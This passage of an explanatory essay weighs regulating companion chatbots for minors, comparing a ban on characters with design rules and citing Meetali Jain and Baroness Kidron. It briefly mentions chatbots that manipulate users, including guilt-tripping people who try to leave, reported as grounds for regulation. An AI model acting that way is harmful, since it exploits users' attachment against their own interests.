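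Extending the rules to every service would make premise 4 more likely to be true but premise 5 harder to defend. A ban on characters alone leaves teenagers with an assistant that can explain chemistry or respond kindly when they have had a bad day, but a ban on everything that can act as a companion would take away that assistant too.

Meetali Jain, the director of Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, called the ban a "good first step" but said it did not change the incentives to design chatbots differently. She pointed out that these products can manipulate adults too. Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who founded a children's digital rights charity, wants chatbots to meet safety rules before they reach any user, as toys and medicines must.

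Jain and Kidron argue that a minimum age doesn't solve the underlying problem, since teenagers get the same product when they turn 18. Rules on design would not require companies to identify minors. They would also make it harder for rival apps to attract minors with looser standards, provided regulators enforced the rules on small developers too. But adults have a stronger claim to decide for themselves what risks to take, including becoming attached to a chatbot. A rule against guilt-tripping users who try to leave would be easy to defend for everyone, but a rule against friendly conversation every evening would be much harder to justify for a lonely 40-year-old than for a 14-year-old.
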